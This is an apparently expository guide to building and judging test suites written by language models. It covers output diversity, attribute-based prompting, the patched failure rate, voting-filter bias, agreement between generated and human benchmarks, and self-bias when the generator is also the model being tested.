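A language model draws its answers to a given prompt from the same probabilities each time, and separate requests don't affect one another. The most likely answers therefore recur. A tester who asks 100 times for a negative sentence about an airline will get many complaints about delays.

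*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes both repetition within a model and sameness across models. Its best-known example comes from asking 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. The researchers reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) used three kinds of embedding and found similar sameness across languages. When it compared only the words, it also found repetition within models.

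In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. The other answers were spread over many less common images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, with no second big cluster. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example exaggerates the problem.

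Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the use of embeddings to measure sameness. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11. But answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to one prompt that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was already about 0.7, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Some convergence remained, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

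Schaeffer and colleagues instead label the idea in each answer and calculate the effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each idea's share of the total. This would also work for constructions in a test suite. If 80% of the generated sentences put "not" before an adjective and four other constructions have 5% each, the effective number is 2.2, not five. However, the score is easy to inflate. Some models listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. The effective number was 6.23 with these lists included and 1.86 among the answers that gave a single metaphor.

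### Changing the prompt each time

If the same prompt brings the same answers, the obvious remedy is to vary the prompt. SynthEval does this by starting each sentence with words from a real review. AttrPrompt, which Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, introduced for writing training data, puts a random set of requirements in each prompt. It works as follows:

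1. ChatGPT suggests attributes that can vary. For news articles these include the subtopic, location, style and length.
2. ChatGPT suggests values for each attribute, and people select the good ones.
3. A filter removes values that could blur the label. For instance, an article on how tariffs affect manufacturers might belong under "economy" or "international business".
4. A program picks one value of each attribute at random and inserts them into the prompt.

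Combining ten subtopics, six locations, five styles and two lengths gives 600 different prompts for each class of news. One might be for a short piece of investigative journalism about defence spending in North America.

Yu and colleagues compared the results with text from a plain prompt and with the same number of texts written by people. They measured the average similarity between pairs of texts in the same class, so a lower score means more diversity.

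| Source of text | Vocabulary: plain prompt | Vocabulary: AttrPrompt | Vocabulary: people | Similarity: plain prompt | Similarity: AttrPrompt | Similarity: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 20,600 | 21,400 | 70,800 | 0.568 | 0.474 | 0.358 |
| Amazon reviews | 11,600 | 14,000 | 44,700 | 0.620 | 0.483 | 0.251 |
| Reddit | 19,900 | 25,400 | 50,800 | 0.818 | 0.474 | 0.261 |
| StackExchange | 13,300 | 17,800 | 52,300 | 0.804 | 0.375 | 0.196 |

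AttrPrompt made a 2023 model's texts of the same class much less alike, but texts written by people still contained two to three times as many different words. Some of that gap may come from differences in length. TestAug lacks this kind of comparison between human and model texts.

The biggest improvement was in topic diversity. An automatic classifier placed 68% of the news articles generated with plain prompts in North America and 0.7% in Africa, while AttrPrompt's articles covered the regions fairly evenly. The method can also make different classes more alike, because they share styles and locations. For news, the average similarity between articles of different classes rose from 0.101 to 0.159.

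A tester could use constructions as one of the attributes, along with topic, length and who is speaking. The filter in the third step matters even more for tests than for training data. Including sarcastic reviews in a positive set would add variety, but it would also make some of the labels wrong.

### More words without more behaviours

BenchMaker uses AttrPrompt and a second method to increase variety. The language model writes five candidates for each question, and the system keeps the one whose word frequencies differ most from those of the earlier questions in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues added this step because the prompt includes earlier questions as examples of difficulty, which they suspected would encourage imitation. A prompt that includes a generator's earlier output should also ask for something different.

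Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of each step on questions based on MATH, a mathematics benchmark written by people. Another language model judged correctness, and they scaled the scores so that the human-written questions scored 1.

| Questions | Word entropy | Knowledge diversity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 8.05 | 0.349 | 1.000 |
| Plain prompt | 7.09 | 0.365 | 0.665 |
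| With AttrPrompt | 8.27 | 0.360 | 0.611 |
| With the best of five candidates | 8.65 | 0.366 | 0.623 |
| With checks on correctness | 8.67 | 0.357 | 1.019 |
| Full BenchMaker, with harder questions | 8.98 | 0.403 | 0.930 |

The first two methods raised word entropy by 22% but did not change knowledge diversity, the measure closest to what a tester wants. They also made the questions slightly less correct, perhaps because the model had more requirements to satisfy at once.

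Knowledge diversity rose only when Yuan and colleagues asked for harder questions. Part of this rise is probably a mathematical effect of the difficulty itself. If models answer independently and each is right with probability p, the expected share of models that get exactly one of two questions right is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. Questions that more models fail can therefore score higher on diversity without testing any new skill. A tester should compare suites of similar difficulty, or look at which models fail which cases.

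Rewording the prompt has similar limits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to the plain request for a metaphor, including one addressed to "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". All five increased the variety of the embeddings, and the strongest ones cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Many more answers also became impossible to classify, and in a test suite such answers are usually invalid cases.

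### Temperature and suppressed words

Temperature controls how readily a language model picks less likely words. A word that is ten times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only about three times as likely (√10) at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature is easy, but the benefits are small. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on generated news and found that raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 with the plain prompt improved accuracy from 76.0% to 76.8%. Switching to AttrPrompt at a temperature of 1.0 improved it to 81.3%, but AttrPrompt's accuracy fell to 79.5% at 2.0.

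Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, had GPT-3 write texts for eight classification tasks at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. They also tried logit suppression, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared often. Raising the temperature and suppressing logits both made the texts more varied, but both also reduced the share of texts that matched their intended label, and suppression reduced it more.

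Suppression is a particularly bad idea for template tests. Chung and colleagues gave the maximum penalty, which divides a token's odds by about 1,800, to any of the 100 most frequent tokens (words or parts of words) that made up at least 1% of the earlier text. In a suite about negation, "not" would soon receive this penalty, and the generator would avoid a word that many of the tests need.

Starting from a few real examples made the labels more accurate, and correcting the wrong labels raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on the most diversified data by 14.4 percentage points. In that experiment, existing models made the corrections in place of people, so the figure shows what near-perfect checking could achieve. A practical approach for testers is to generate varied cases first and then check the labels, allowing for more checking than a repetitive suite would need.

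### Several generators

Using generators from different companies should make the tests more diverse, but not in proportion to the number of generators. Fifteen models from three companies still mostly compared time to a river. Models do have some habits of their own, though. *Artificial Hivemind* pooled the answers of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight of them, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22. Mixing generators also keeps any one model's habits from dominating the suite, which is relevant to self-bias, the subject of *Silencer* (2025).

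A tester can easily measure the benefit of a second generator by counting the constructions in 100 of its sentences that the first one never used. If there are eight, the second generator is worth keeping, but if the sentences add only new nouns, a longer pool of nouns would have the same effect.

### Choosing which cases to keep

Generating more cases than needed and discarding near-duplicates is often easier than getting varied output from the start. But a filter based on embeddings might treat "The food is poor" and "The food is not poor" as duplicates and delete one. A safer filter replaces the slot words with the slot names, so that "I didn't love the food" becomes "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", and keeps a fixed number of cases for each pattern.

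Some evidence suggests that choosing varied inputs reveals more failures. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) compared random selection with several ways of choosing varied inputs. The varied selections generally did better, but the size of the gain depended on the task and the distance measure. In one comparison, neither distance measures based on short word sequences nor those based on embeddings significantly improved on random selection. A measure based on file compression, which treats two texts as similar if they compress well together, did better on inputs such as strings of brackets, which have little meaning for an embedding to represent.

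Searching for failures can also make a test suite less diverse. *STELLAR* generates new tests near the ones that have already made an application fail, so it finds many failures of a few kinds. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), by the same developers, aims to correct this by making the variety of failures a goal of the search alongside their number. People who search by hand can similarly limit the number of failures they collect from each template. After 20 failures from one template, further fillings are unlikely to reveal much, and the time is better spent on a new construction.

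## Judging whether a generated suite finds real faults

A suite's failure rate can rise without the suite revealing any more faults, so a high rate doesn't prove that the suite is good, though researchers often present it as proof. Harder cases raise the rate, including sentences so full of typos that people can't read them either. Wrong labels also raise it, especially for a good model, and so does discarding cases that the model passes. If a model fails 100 of 1,000 cases and the tester discards half of the 900 passes, the failure rate rises from 10% to about 18%, but the failures are the same 100.

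Yang and colleagues argue against comparing two suites by their failure rates. A suite should be judged by how many faults it finds, and the suite with the lower failure rate may contain more failing cases. Counting failing cases is also unreliable, because dozens of failures can come from one fault.

### Patching the model with each suite

Yang and colleagues propose a different measure, the patched failure rate. They fine-tune the tested model on each suite, which means training it further on those cases, and see which suite repairs more. It takes four steps:

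1. Pool the suites and draw a random sample of cases as a shared test set.
2. Remove those cases from each suite. What remains of suite n is its training set.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each training set, which gives a patched model Mₙ.
4. Run every patched model on the shared test set and calculate

patched failure rate = (1/|T|) Σ 1[Mₙ(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here T is the shared test set, |T| is its size, and the bracket is 1 when the patched model's answer differs from the label yᵢ. A lower rate is better, on the assumption that a suite that exposes more faults also gives the model more to learn from.

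Yang and colleagues repeated this with five random splits for each model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the splits, in percent.

| Task and model | Before patching | Patched with CheckList | Patched with TestAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: ALBERT | 32.6 ± 5.7 | 13.4 ± 6.5 | 11.3 ± 10.0 |
| Sentiment: BERT | 33.9 ± 6.1 | 9.0 ± 4.2 | 8.3 ± 4.2 |
| Sentiment: DistilBERT | 29.5 ± 10.9 | 6.5 ± 3.4 | 3.9 ± 2.1 |
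| Sentiment: RoBERTa | 14.2 ± 6.1 | 3.7 ± 2.3 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |
| Paraphrase: ALBERT | 38.1 ± 3.8 | 7.1 ± 0.8 | 0.6 ± 0.4 |
| Paraphrase: BERT | 36.0 ± 4.9 | 6.2 ± 1.5 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| Paraphrase: DistilBERT | 49.8 ± 10.2 | 12.5 ± 16.4 | 1.1 ± 2.4 |
| Inference: ALBERT | 42.8 ± 1.9 | 30.1 ± 4.2 | 23.0 ± 1.6 |
| Inference: DistilBERT | 34.7 ± 3.6 | 23.6 ± 6.1 | 16.5 ± 3.9 |
| Inference: RoBERTa-large | 17.8 ± 4.0 | 8.3 ± 3.1 | 8.0 ± 3.1 |

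The gain on paraphrase detection is clear. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, failed 7.1% of the shared cases after training on CheckList's suite and 0.6% after training on TestAug's, and the spreads are far too small to explain the difference. On sentiment the spreads overlap heavily, and ALBERT's difference of 2.1 percentage points is less than half its standard error if the two sets of splits are treated as independent. TestAug has the lower mean failure rate in all ten rows. This is some evidence in its favour, but the models for each task share the same sentences, so the ten results aren't independent.

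TestAug also did worse on some capabilities, including the order of events for ALBERT on sentiment, vocabulary for BERT on paraphrases, and both omitted words and unstated assumptions for RoBERTa-large on inference. A tester who cares about one capability should look at the result for that capability instead of the average.

Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the TestAug suite to find out which ones helped. Most of the improvement came from the new sentences GPT-3 wrote directly, and the cases generated from recovered templates added little. When GPT-3's sentences were removed, ALBERT's failure rate on paraphrases after patching went back up to 5.8%. With only the template cases removed, it was 0.4%, slightly better than with the full suite. Leaving out the template cases improved the result in four of the seven comparisons of this kind.

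### What the patched failure rate misses

The shared test set comes from the two suites being compared, so it contains sentences in GPT-3's style. Only the model patched with TestAug was trained on such sentences. Because GPT-3 imitated CheckList's seeds, TestAug's training set probably prepares a model for both parts of the test, while CheckList's prepares it mainly for the CheckList part. A fairer test set would come from a third, independently written suite.

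The size of the training sets may also matter, since a model usually learns more from more examples. Yang and colleagues don't say they made the two sets the same size. If they didn't, a larger improvement from one set could be due to having more tests rather than better ones.

Wrong labels can even improve the score. Suppose a faulty template labels "I didn't regret the flight" as negative, and its fillings end up in both the training set and the shared test set. The patched model learns the mistake, repeats it on the test, and passes. A model patched with a suite that lacks the template wouldn't learn the mistake, so it would have a higher failure rate on the same test set.

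A model can also pass by learning a shortcut. If every training sentence with "No one" is negative, the model may learn to answer "negative" whenever those words appear. Yang and colleagues report each model's error rate on ordinary held-out data before patching but not afterwards, so readers can't tell whether patching hurt performance elsewhere.

The measure only works on models that the tester can fine-tune, so Yang and colleagues left out the commercial services. It seems most useful to a developer who already plans to train on the failures, since it measures how well that training will work.

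### AutoTestForge's failure rates

Xing and colleagues compared the failure rates of four small models on sentiment and four on sentence similarity. On sentiment, the average failure rate was 30.89% with AutoTestForge, 15.97% with CheckList and 17.75% with TestAug. On similarity, it was 34.58% with AutoTestForge, 17.83% with CheckList and 15.90% with TestAug.

They also compared it with existing datasets and report an advantage of 22.01 percentage points "across both tasks", but that figure is for sentiment alone, where the datasets had an average failure rate of 8.88%. For similarity, the datasets averaged 23.13%, so the advantage is 11.45 points. The similarity results also show that a failure rate can be a poor measure of real faults. The models were trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora and got 9.12% of such pairs wrong, compared with 35.34% on a dataset of news sentences.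 Some of those errors may be real faults, but others probably arise because the two datasets use different standards for labelling a pair "same" or "different".

For the two modes that use a language model, the main results also give only the highest of three average failure rates for each tested model. The three rates come from separate sets of templates generated by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The reported rate is the highest in all 16 cases, but Xing and colleagues don't mention choosing it for that reason. The next table compares their reported rates with the average over the three generators, calculated from their detailed results.

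| Templates | Sentiment, reported | Sentiment, average | Similarity, reported | Similarity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled only: Human & Human | 15.97% | – | 17.83% | – |
| Filled only: Human & AI | 22.06% | 15.8% | 25.00% | 20.8% |
| Filled only: AI & AI | 29.03% | 18.3% | 26.64% | 18.6% |
| Full AutoTestForge: Human & Human | 32.11% | – | 36.82% | – |
| Full AutoTestForge: Human & AI | 29.03% | 26.2% | 32.88% | 28.5% |
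| Full AutoTestForge: AI & AI | 31.51% | 25.7% | 34.04% | 30.0% |

Using the averages lowers AutoTestForge's overall rate from 30.89% to about 28.0% on sentiment and from 34.58% to about 31.8% on similarity. Both rates are still far above CheckList's, so selection explains only part of AutoTestForge's lead.

Selection matters much more in the comparison of human and model templates. Xing and colleagues conclude that a language model writes better templates than people, because the templates it wrote alone had a failure rate 13.06 points higher on sentiment before any further processing. That gap relies on a copying error. The 29.03% for unprocessed AI & AI templates and the four model results behind it are identical to the row for fully processed Human & AI templates. In the detailed results, the best generator's rate is 27.95% and the average is 18.3%, which is only about two points above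 the rate for human templates.

The three generators differed by far more than that. Unprocessed AI & AI templates for sentiment had a failure rate of 11.64% when Claude wrote them and 27.95% when Llama did. Each generator wrote only one set of 36 templates per mode, so some of this gap may be due to chance.

After processing, the human templates have the highest rate in both tasks, even against the best of three generators. Xing and colleagues state that model-written templates do better both before and after processing, but their table supports at most the claim about before processing.

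So the failure rate doubled mainly because of the processing, not because of who wrote the templates. The processing includes the three attack methods, which neither baseline had. For DistilBERT on sentiment, the attack cases usually had failure rates above 50%, far higher than those of any other part of the suite. The sentences that RoBERTa produced by filling in masked words had a relatively low failure rate.

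### Tested models that were also voters

AutoTestForge ends with a vote among five classifiers and drops every case where all five agree with the label. In each task, two of the four models that Xing and colleagues tested were also voters, loaded from the same downloadable files. These were BERT and RoBERTa for sentiment, and RoBERTa and XLNet for similarity.

This guarantees that a voter's failures stay in the suite. If BERT gets a case wrong, the five voters can't all agree with the label, so the system keeps the case. It removes most of the cases that BERT gets right.

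If all the labels are correct and five independent voters are each right 95% of the time, the system drops 77.4% of the cases. The other 22.6% survive, and they include every case that a given voter got wrong, which is 5% of the original total. On the surviving cases, that voter's failure rate is

0.05 / 0.226 = 22%

The failure rate has more than quadrupled, although the model hasn't changed and the suite has found no new fault. A model that is right 19 times in 20 now appears to fail a fifth of the cases. A model outside the panel with the same accuracy, and with errors independent of the voters' errors, would still fail 5% of them. In practice its errors would overlap with theirs, so its failure rate would rise too, but usually by less.

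The results for the human templates, before and after processing, fit this pattern in part.

| Tested model | Also a voter? | Filled only | Full AutoTestForge | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: DistilBERT | no | 28.72% | 33.91% | 5.2 |
| Sentiment: ALBERT | no | 17.02% | 34.17% | 17.2 |
| Sentiment: BERT | yes | 13.29% | 31.08% | 17.8 |
| Sentiment: RoBERTa | yes | 4.83% | 29.30% | 24.5 |
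| Similarity: ALBERT | no | 32.58% | 35.39% | 2.8 |
| Similarity: BERT | no | 25.86% | 39.23% | 13.4 |
| Similarity: RoBERTa | yes | 8.75% | 33.66% | 24.9 |
| Similarity: XLNet | yes | 4.14% | 39.01% | 34.9 |

The voters' rates rose by 25.5 points on average and the others' by 9.6. But the voters were also the better models to begin with, so the attacks had more correct answers to overturn. ALBERT and BERT are the closest comparison because they started at similar rates on sentiment, and the voter's rate rose hardly any more than the other's. The arithmetic shows that the bias exists, but we can't tell from these figures how large it was.

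The processing hid a large difference between models. With the human templates as written, XLNet failed 4% of the similarity cases and BERT failed 26%. After processing, both failed 39%. A tester choosing between the two would be better off with the unprocessed templates. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping the models they are testing off the panel and calculating the failure rate before dropping any easy cases.

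### Generated tests against human-written ones

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had a language model write new versions of two respected reading tests, CondaQA and DROP, from the same guidelines, and compared the results. CondaQA tests negation. Each question goes with a passage and three edited versions of it: one that rewords the negation, one that changes what it applies to, and one that removes it. DROP asks questions that require counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a passage.

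For example, one CondaQA passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". In the edited version, only the automobile survives. A model asked whether the man could still use his guitar has to give a different answer for each version.

Gill and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the generator. The instructions originally written for crowd workers produced valid CondaQA questions at most 25% of the time, so they wrote their own prompts and improved them in rounds. They had the model write eight questions for each passage, used further prompts to filter them, and kept the first to pass. In the final check, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. Validity was lowest, at 65.0%, for edits that add a reasoning step to a DROP question, and highest, at 98.2%, for edits that remove a negation.

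Adding a list of reasoning types to the prompt, along with a filter, raised validity on DROP from 43.8% to 75.0%, but a similar list lowered it on CondaQA from 81.2% to 37.5%. The best DROP prompt scored 100% on the 16 examples used to choose it, then 88.7% on the larger sample. A tester who picks the best of several prompts on a small sample should expect a lower score on a larger one.

Sixteen NLP researchers and doctoral students then compared generated and human-written items without knowing which were which. They judged the generated items valid more often than the human-written ones in four of six categories, including CondaQA questions (64.5% versus 58.1%).

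The generated items were also easier. Gill and colleagues ran five models on both versions, using only generated items that one of the researchers had judged valid and whose answer at least two of three crowd workers agreed on. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and a word-overlap score for DROP.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
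| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the generated version, by about 7 points on average for CondaQA and 21 for DROP. The DROP gap is large partly because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. Both versions used the same passages, so the generated questions were easier than the human-written ones in this sample, but they may be no easier than typical DROP questions.

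The CondaQA gap is weaker when a model has to answer a question correctly for all four passages. The average rose only from 41.9% to 44.1%, and Llama fell from 51.2% to 36.4%. There were only 44 generated sets of four passages, so each set counts for more than two percentage points and Llama's fall could easily be chance. Requiring crowd workers to agree may also have removed some of the harder generated items.

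One likely reason for the difference is that the model followed its instructions too closely. Generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for human-written ones, and Gill and colleagues suspect that people add variety the guidelines don't ask for. They still recommend using language models to write many simple, CheckList-style tests, with people writing the tests for rare and complicated cases. That seems right for template suites, where each case should be simple and the difficulty should come from the construction.

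Later comparisons don't all find that generated tests are easier. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), 13 models answered questions from company documents that contradicted one another. They recognised the conflict in 36.0% of 27 natural cases and 32.2% of 282 synthetic ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 27 natural cases, the comparison could miss a moderate difference in difficulty. The models' answers were also less faithful to the documents on the synthetic cases. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), models graded 48 mathematical proofs from a human-marked set and 48 synthetic ones. They did slightly better on the synthetic set, and their results on the two sets correlated at 0.89.

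### Do generated tests rank models the same way?

An easier suite can still be useful for choosing a model if it ranks the models correctly. Agreement testing checks this by running several models on a generated suite and a human-written one and comparing the rankings.

Kendall's tau compares the models in pairs. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, without ties,

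τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Spearman's correlation instead uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and average 0 for random orders.

In Gill and colleagues' results for DROP, for example, the human-written and generated versions rank the five models identically, so τ and ρ are both 1, even though the scores differ by about 21 points. On CondaQA, GPT-4o goes from last to first. Four of the ten pairs of models keep their order and six reverse it, so τ = −0.2, and ρ = −0.3. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones even for ranking models. But on the generated CondaQA questions, the first and last models are only about five questions apart out of 59, so a different sample might well have produced another order.

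*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with more datasets. Six language models generated test data for three tasks, then performed the tasks on the generated data and on 200 real examples from each of six datasets. The table shows Spearman's correlation between the models' rankings on generated and real data, where the ranking on generated data uses each model's average score over the six generated sets.

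| Task | Dataset | Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | SNIPS | F1 | 0.94 |
| Recognising what a user wants | ATIS | F1 | 0.94 |
| Rating sentence similarity | Headlines | Pearson | 0.83 |
| Rating sentence similarity | Tweets | Pearson | 0.83 |
| Finding names in text | Literature | partial match | 0.60 |
| Finding names in text | Politics | partial match | 0.20 |

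With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that two models next to each other in the ranking have swapped places. A correlation of 0.60 or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the name-finding results provide little evidence of agreement. Other measures for the same task gave correlations as high as 0.94, so the result depends heavily on which measure the tester uses. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the task's greater complexity.

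The generated data ranked models well enough for a tester to pick one, but its scores were too inaccurate to predict how often that model would fail. On ATIS, a set of flight enquiries, the mean squared difference between real and generated F1 scores was 0.06, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 percentage points.

### How much agreement to expect

Even two human-written tests of the same skill won't rank models identically. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes splitting saved answers to one mathematics benchmark into halves. Among models near the top of the scale, the second half preserved 24 of the first half's 32 pairwise orders and reversed eight. That gives a tau of 0.5, which would be only moderate by the standard of *Benchmark^2* (2026), where high consistency between benchmarks starts at 0.7.

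*STRABLE* (2026) derives that the expected disagreement between two independent benchmarks of N datasets each shrinks exponentially as N increases, at a rate set by the two models that are hardest to tell apart. A tester should therefore split the human-written suite in half, measure how well the halves agree, and use that figure, rather than perfect agreement, as the standard for the generated suite. Template suites should be split by template, because having fillings of the same template in both halves would make the halves look more consistent than they are.

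More recent results range from strong agreement to almost none. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had models write questions from given passages and compared them with human questions about the same passages. When they mixed questions from five generators, the rankings of 13 models on generated and human questions correlated at 0.91 for multiple-choice questions but only 0.61 for open-ended ones. They write that their findings don't depend on the format, which is hard to reconcile with those two correlations.

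The correlation also depended on which model generated the questions, ranging for multiple-choice questions from 0.25 with a small Llama model to 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%, so the scores barely distinguished the models. A language model had also rewritten the human questions to make sense without the passage and added wrong options to most of them. This could have made them more like the generated questions, although using a different model for the rewriting hardly changed the results.

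In a harder trial, Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from textbooks to imitate six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Models' scores on the generated and original questions had a correlation of 0.83. That is good agreement for questions not based on the originals, but the models ranged from about 3 billion parameters to leading commercial systems of the time, and such large differences are easy to rank. Majurski and Matuszek also checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found 111 completely correct.

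Agreement was much worse in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), which studies systems that look up documents before answering. When the researchers changed only the system's language model, the five models often ranked differently on synthetic questions than on human ones, and tau was sometimes below zero.

The least encouraging results come from *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five AI agents 16 hours each to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark, once for a set of software repairs and once for a set of command-line tasks. The agents wrote about 50 new tasks and a scoring program, and could see how seven models had done on the original. Zhu and colleagues then tested the ten substitutes on those seven models and three others.

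The substitutes ordered between 41% and 69% of model pairs correctly, with an average of 53%, while guessing would get about 50%. One ordered 70% of the pairs correctly among the seven visible models, but only 14% of the pairs that included a new model. Six of the ten also shrank the differences between models to less than half their original size. Replacing hours of software work with short tasks is much harder than writing sentences about airlines, so template suites should do better than this. But the experiment is a good reason to check agreement on models that weren't used to build the suite.

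### Agreement is not the same as finding faults

A suite can rank models perfectly without revealing any new faults. If every case is an easy sentence from a film review, the better models will score higher, just as they do on SST-2. But a suite that reveals an unknown weakness may rank models differently from existing tests because it measures that weakness. RoBERTa does well on SST-2 but badly on retracted opinions, so a suite full of those would rank it far lower than SST-2 does.

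Agreement between a generated suite and a human-written one is most informative when both test the same behaviour, for example when both use negation templates. If two such suites disagree, the tester should look for wrong labels before concluding that either has found a real fault.

The most direct way to compare two suites is to count confirmed faults. A tester can draw 100 failures at random from each suite, discard those with wrong or doubtful labels, and sort the rest by apparent cause. For each cause, the tester writes a few new sentences with the same construction but different words, and checks whether the model fails those too. A suite that yields nine confirmed causes has found more faults than one that yields three, even if its failure rate is lower. This takes a few hours of reading and works on any model, including those the tester can't fine-tune.

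## When the model that wrote the tests is also tested

A test suite can reveal real faults and still give one of the tested models an unfair advantage. This is most likely when that model wrote the suite. Testers can easily end up in this position because the best available generator is often a model they also want to evaluate.

The resulting advantage, self-bias, can come from four sources:

- Familiar topics. A generator tends to write about things that were common in its training data, and it probably classifies those best.
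- Familiar style. It may understand its own phrasing more reliably than another model's.
- Its own wrong labels. If it mislabels a case, it will probably give the same wrong answer when tested, and the suite will count that answer as correct.
- Its own scoring. If it also marks the answers, it may give its own answers higher marks.

Scoring is rarely a problem for template tests, because a program compares each answer with a fixed label. It becomes a problem only when the tested model writes free text that another model has to judge. Style can vary little in a short template, especially if a person supplied the slot entries. The main danger is a wrong label, because a template's label applies to every filling.

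### How a wrong label becomes a correct answer

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 test cases and mislabels 12% of them. When tested, it repeats 80% of those mistakes, while another model makes only 20% of those mistakes. Both models are right on 90% of the correctly labelled cases.

| Cases counted as correct | Generator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Of 880 with correct labels | 792 | 792 |
| Of 120 with wrong labels | 96 | 24 |
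| Score | 88.8% | 81.6% |

The models are equally accurate on the sound cases, but the generator scores 7.2 percentage points higher overall. The result is even more misleading if the task has only two labels, because a model that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. The rival is therefore right on 96 of the 120 mislabelled cases and the generator on only 24. The rival's true accuracy is 88.8% and the generator's is 81.6%, the reverse of their scores.

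The lead from wrong labels equals the label noise multiplied by the difference between the shares of mistakes that the two models repeat. Here that is 0.12 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 7.2 points. If the tester cuts the noise to 3%, the lead falls to 1.8 points.

*Silencer*, a study of self-bias by the developers of BenchMaker, includes a proof that models agree with their own labels more than with one another's on average. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. If the model labels the question and later answers it independently, the two answers match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)². Averaged over T models, this exceeds the rate of agreement with labels from a randomly chosen model in the group by

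(1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

This is never negative, and it is zero only when all the models have the same probabilities. Suppose one model calls a sentence positive 90% of the time and another calls it positive 30% of the time. The first agrees with its own labels 82% of the time and the second 58%, an average of 70%. If the labels instead come from a model picked at random from the pair, the average agreement is 52%.

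The proof doesn't cover each model separately. The second model's answers match its own labels 58% of the time, but would match 70% of the time if the labeller always answered "negative". Self-bias is therefore strongest in models that consistently give the same wrong answer.

A generator can't benefit from its own labels if people assign them, as they did for SynthEval's templates.

### Measuring self-bias against human tests

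*Silencer* measures how much better a model does on its own test than on a human-written one. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the researchers first divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models:

self-bias = (model's score / average score, own test) − (model's score / average score, human test)

If a model scores 84% on its own test and the average is 70%, its relative score is 1.2. If it scores 77% on the human test and the average is again 70%, its relative score there is 1.1, so its self-bias is 0.1.

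The researchers had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests with BenchMaker and take one another's tests. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics, measured against the human-written MATH benchmark, and 0.058 in language understanding, measured against MMLU-Pro. If the average score were 70%, these would be leads of about 7 and 4 percentage points.

The human benchmarks are an imperfect standard because some of the models had probably seen them in training. A statistical check found signs of this in two of the seven models for mathematics and in four for language understanding. A model that has seen a human test scores too high on it, which makes that model's self-bias look smaller and can make the other models' self-bias look larger.

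The researchers then tried to measure three of the sources separately, changing one part of the test at a time.

| Source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human questions, labelled by the model | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topics | The model's questions, reworded and labelled by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human questions, reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |
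| Total self-bias, measured directly | The model's own questions and labels | 0.103 | 0.058 |

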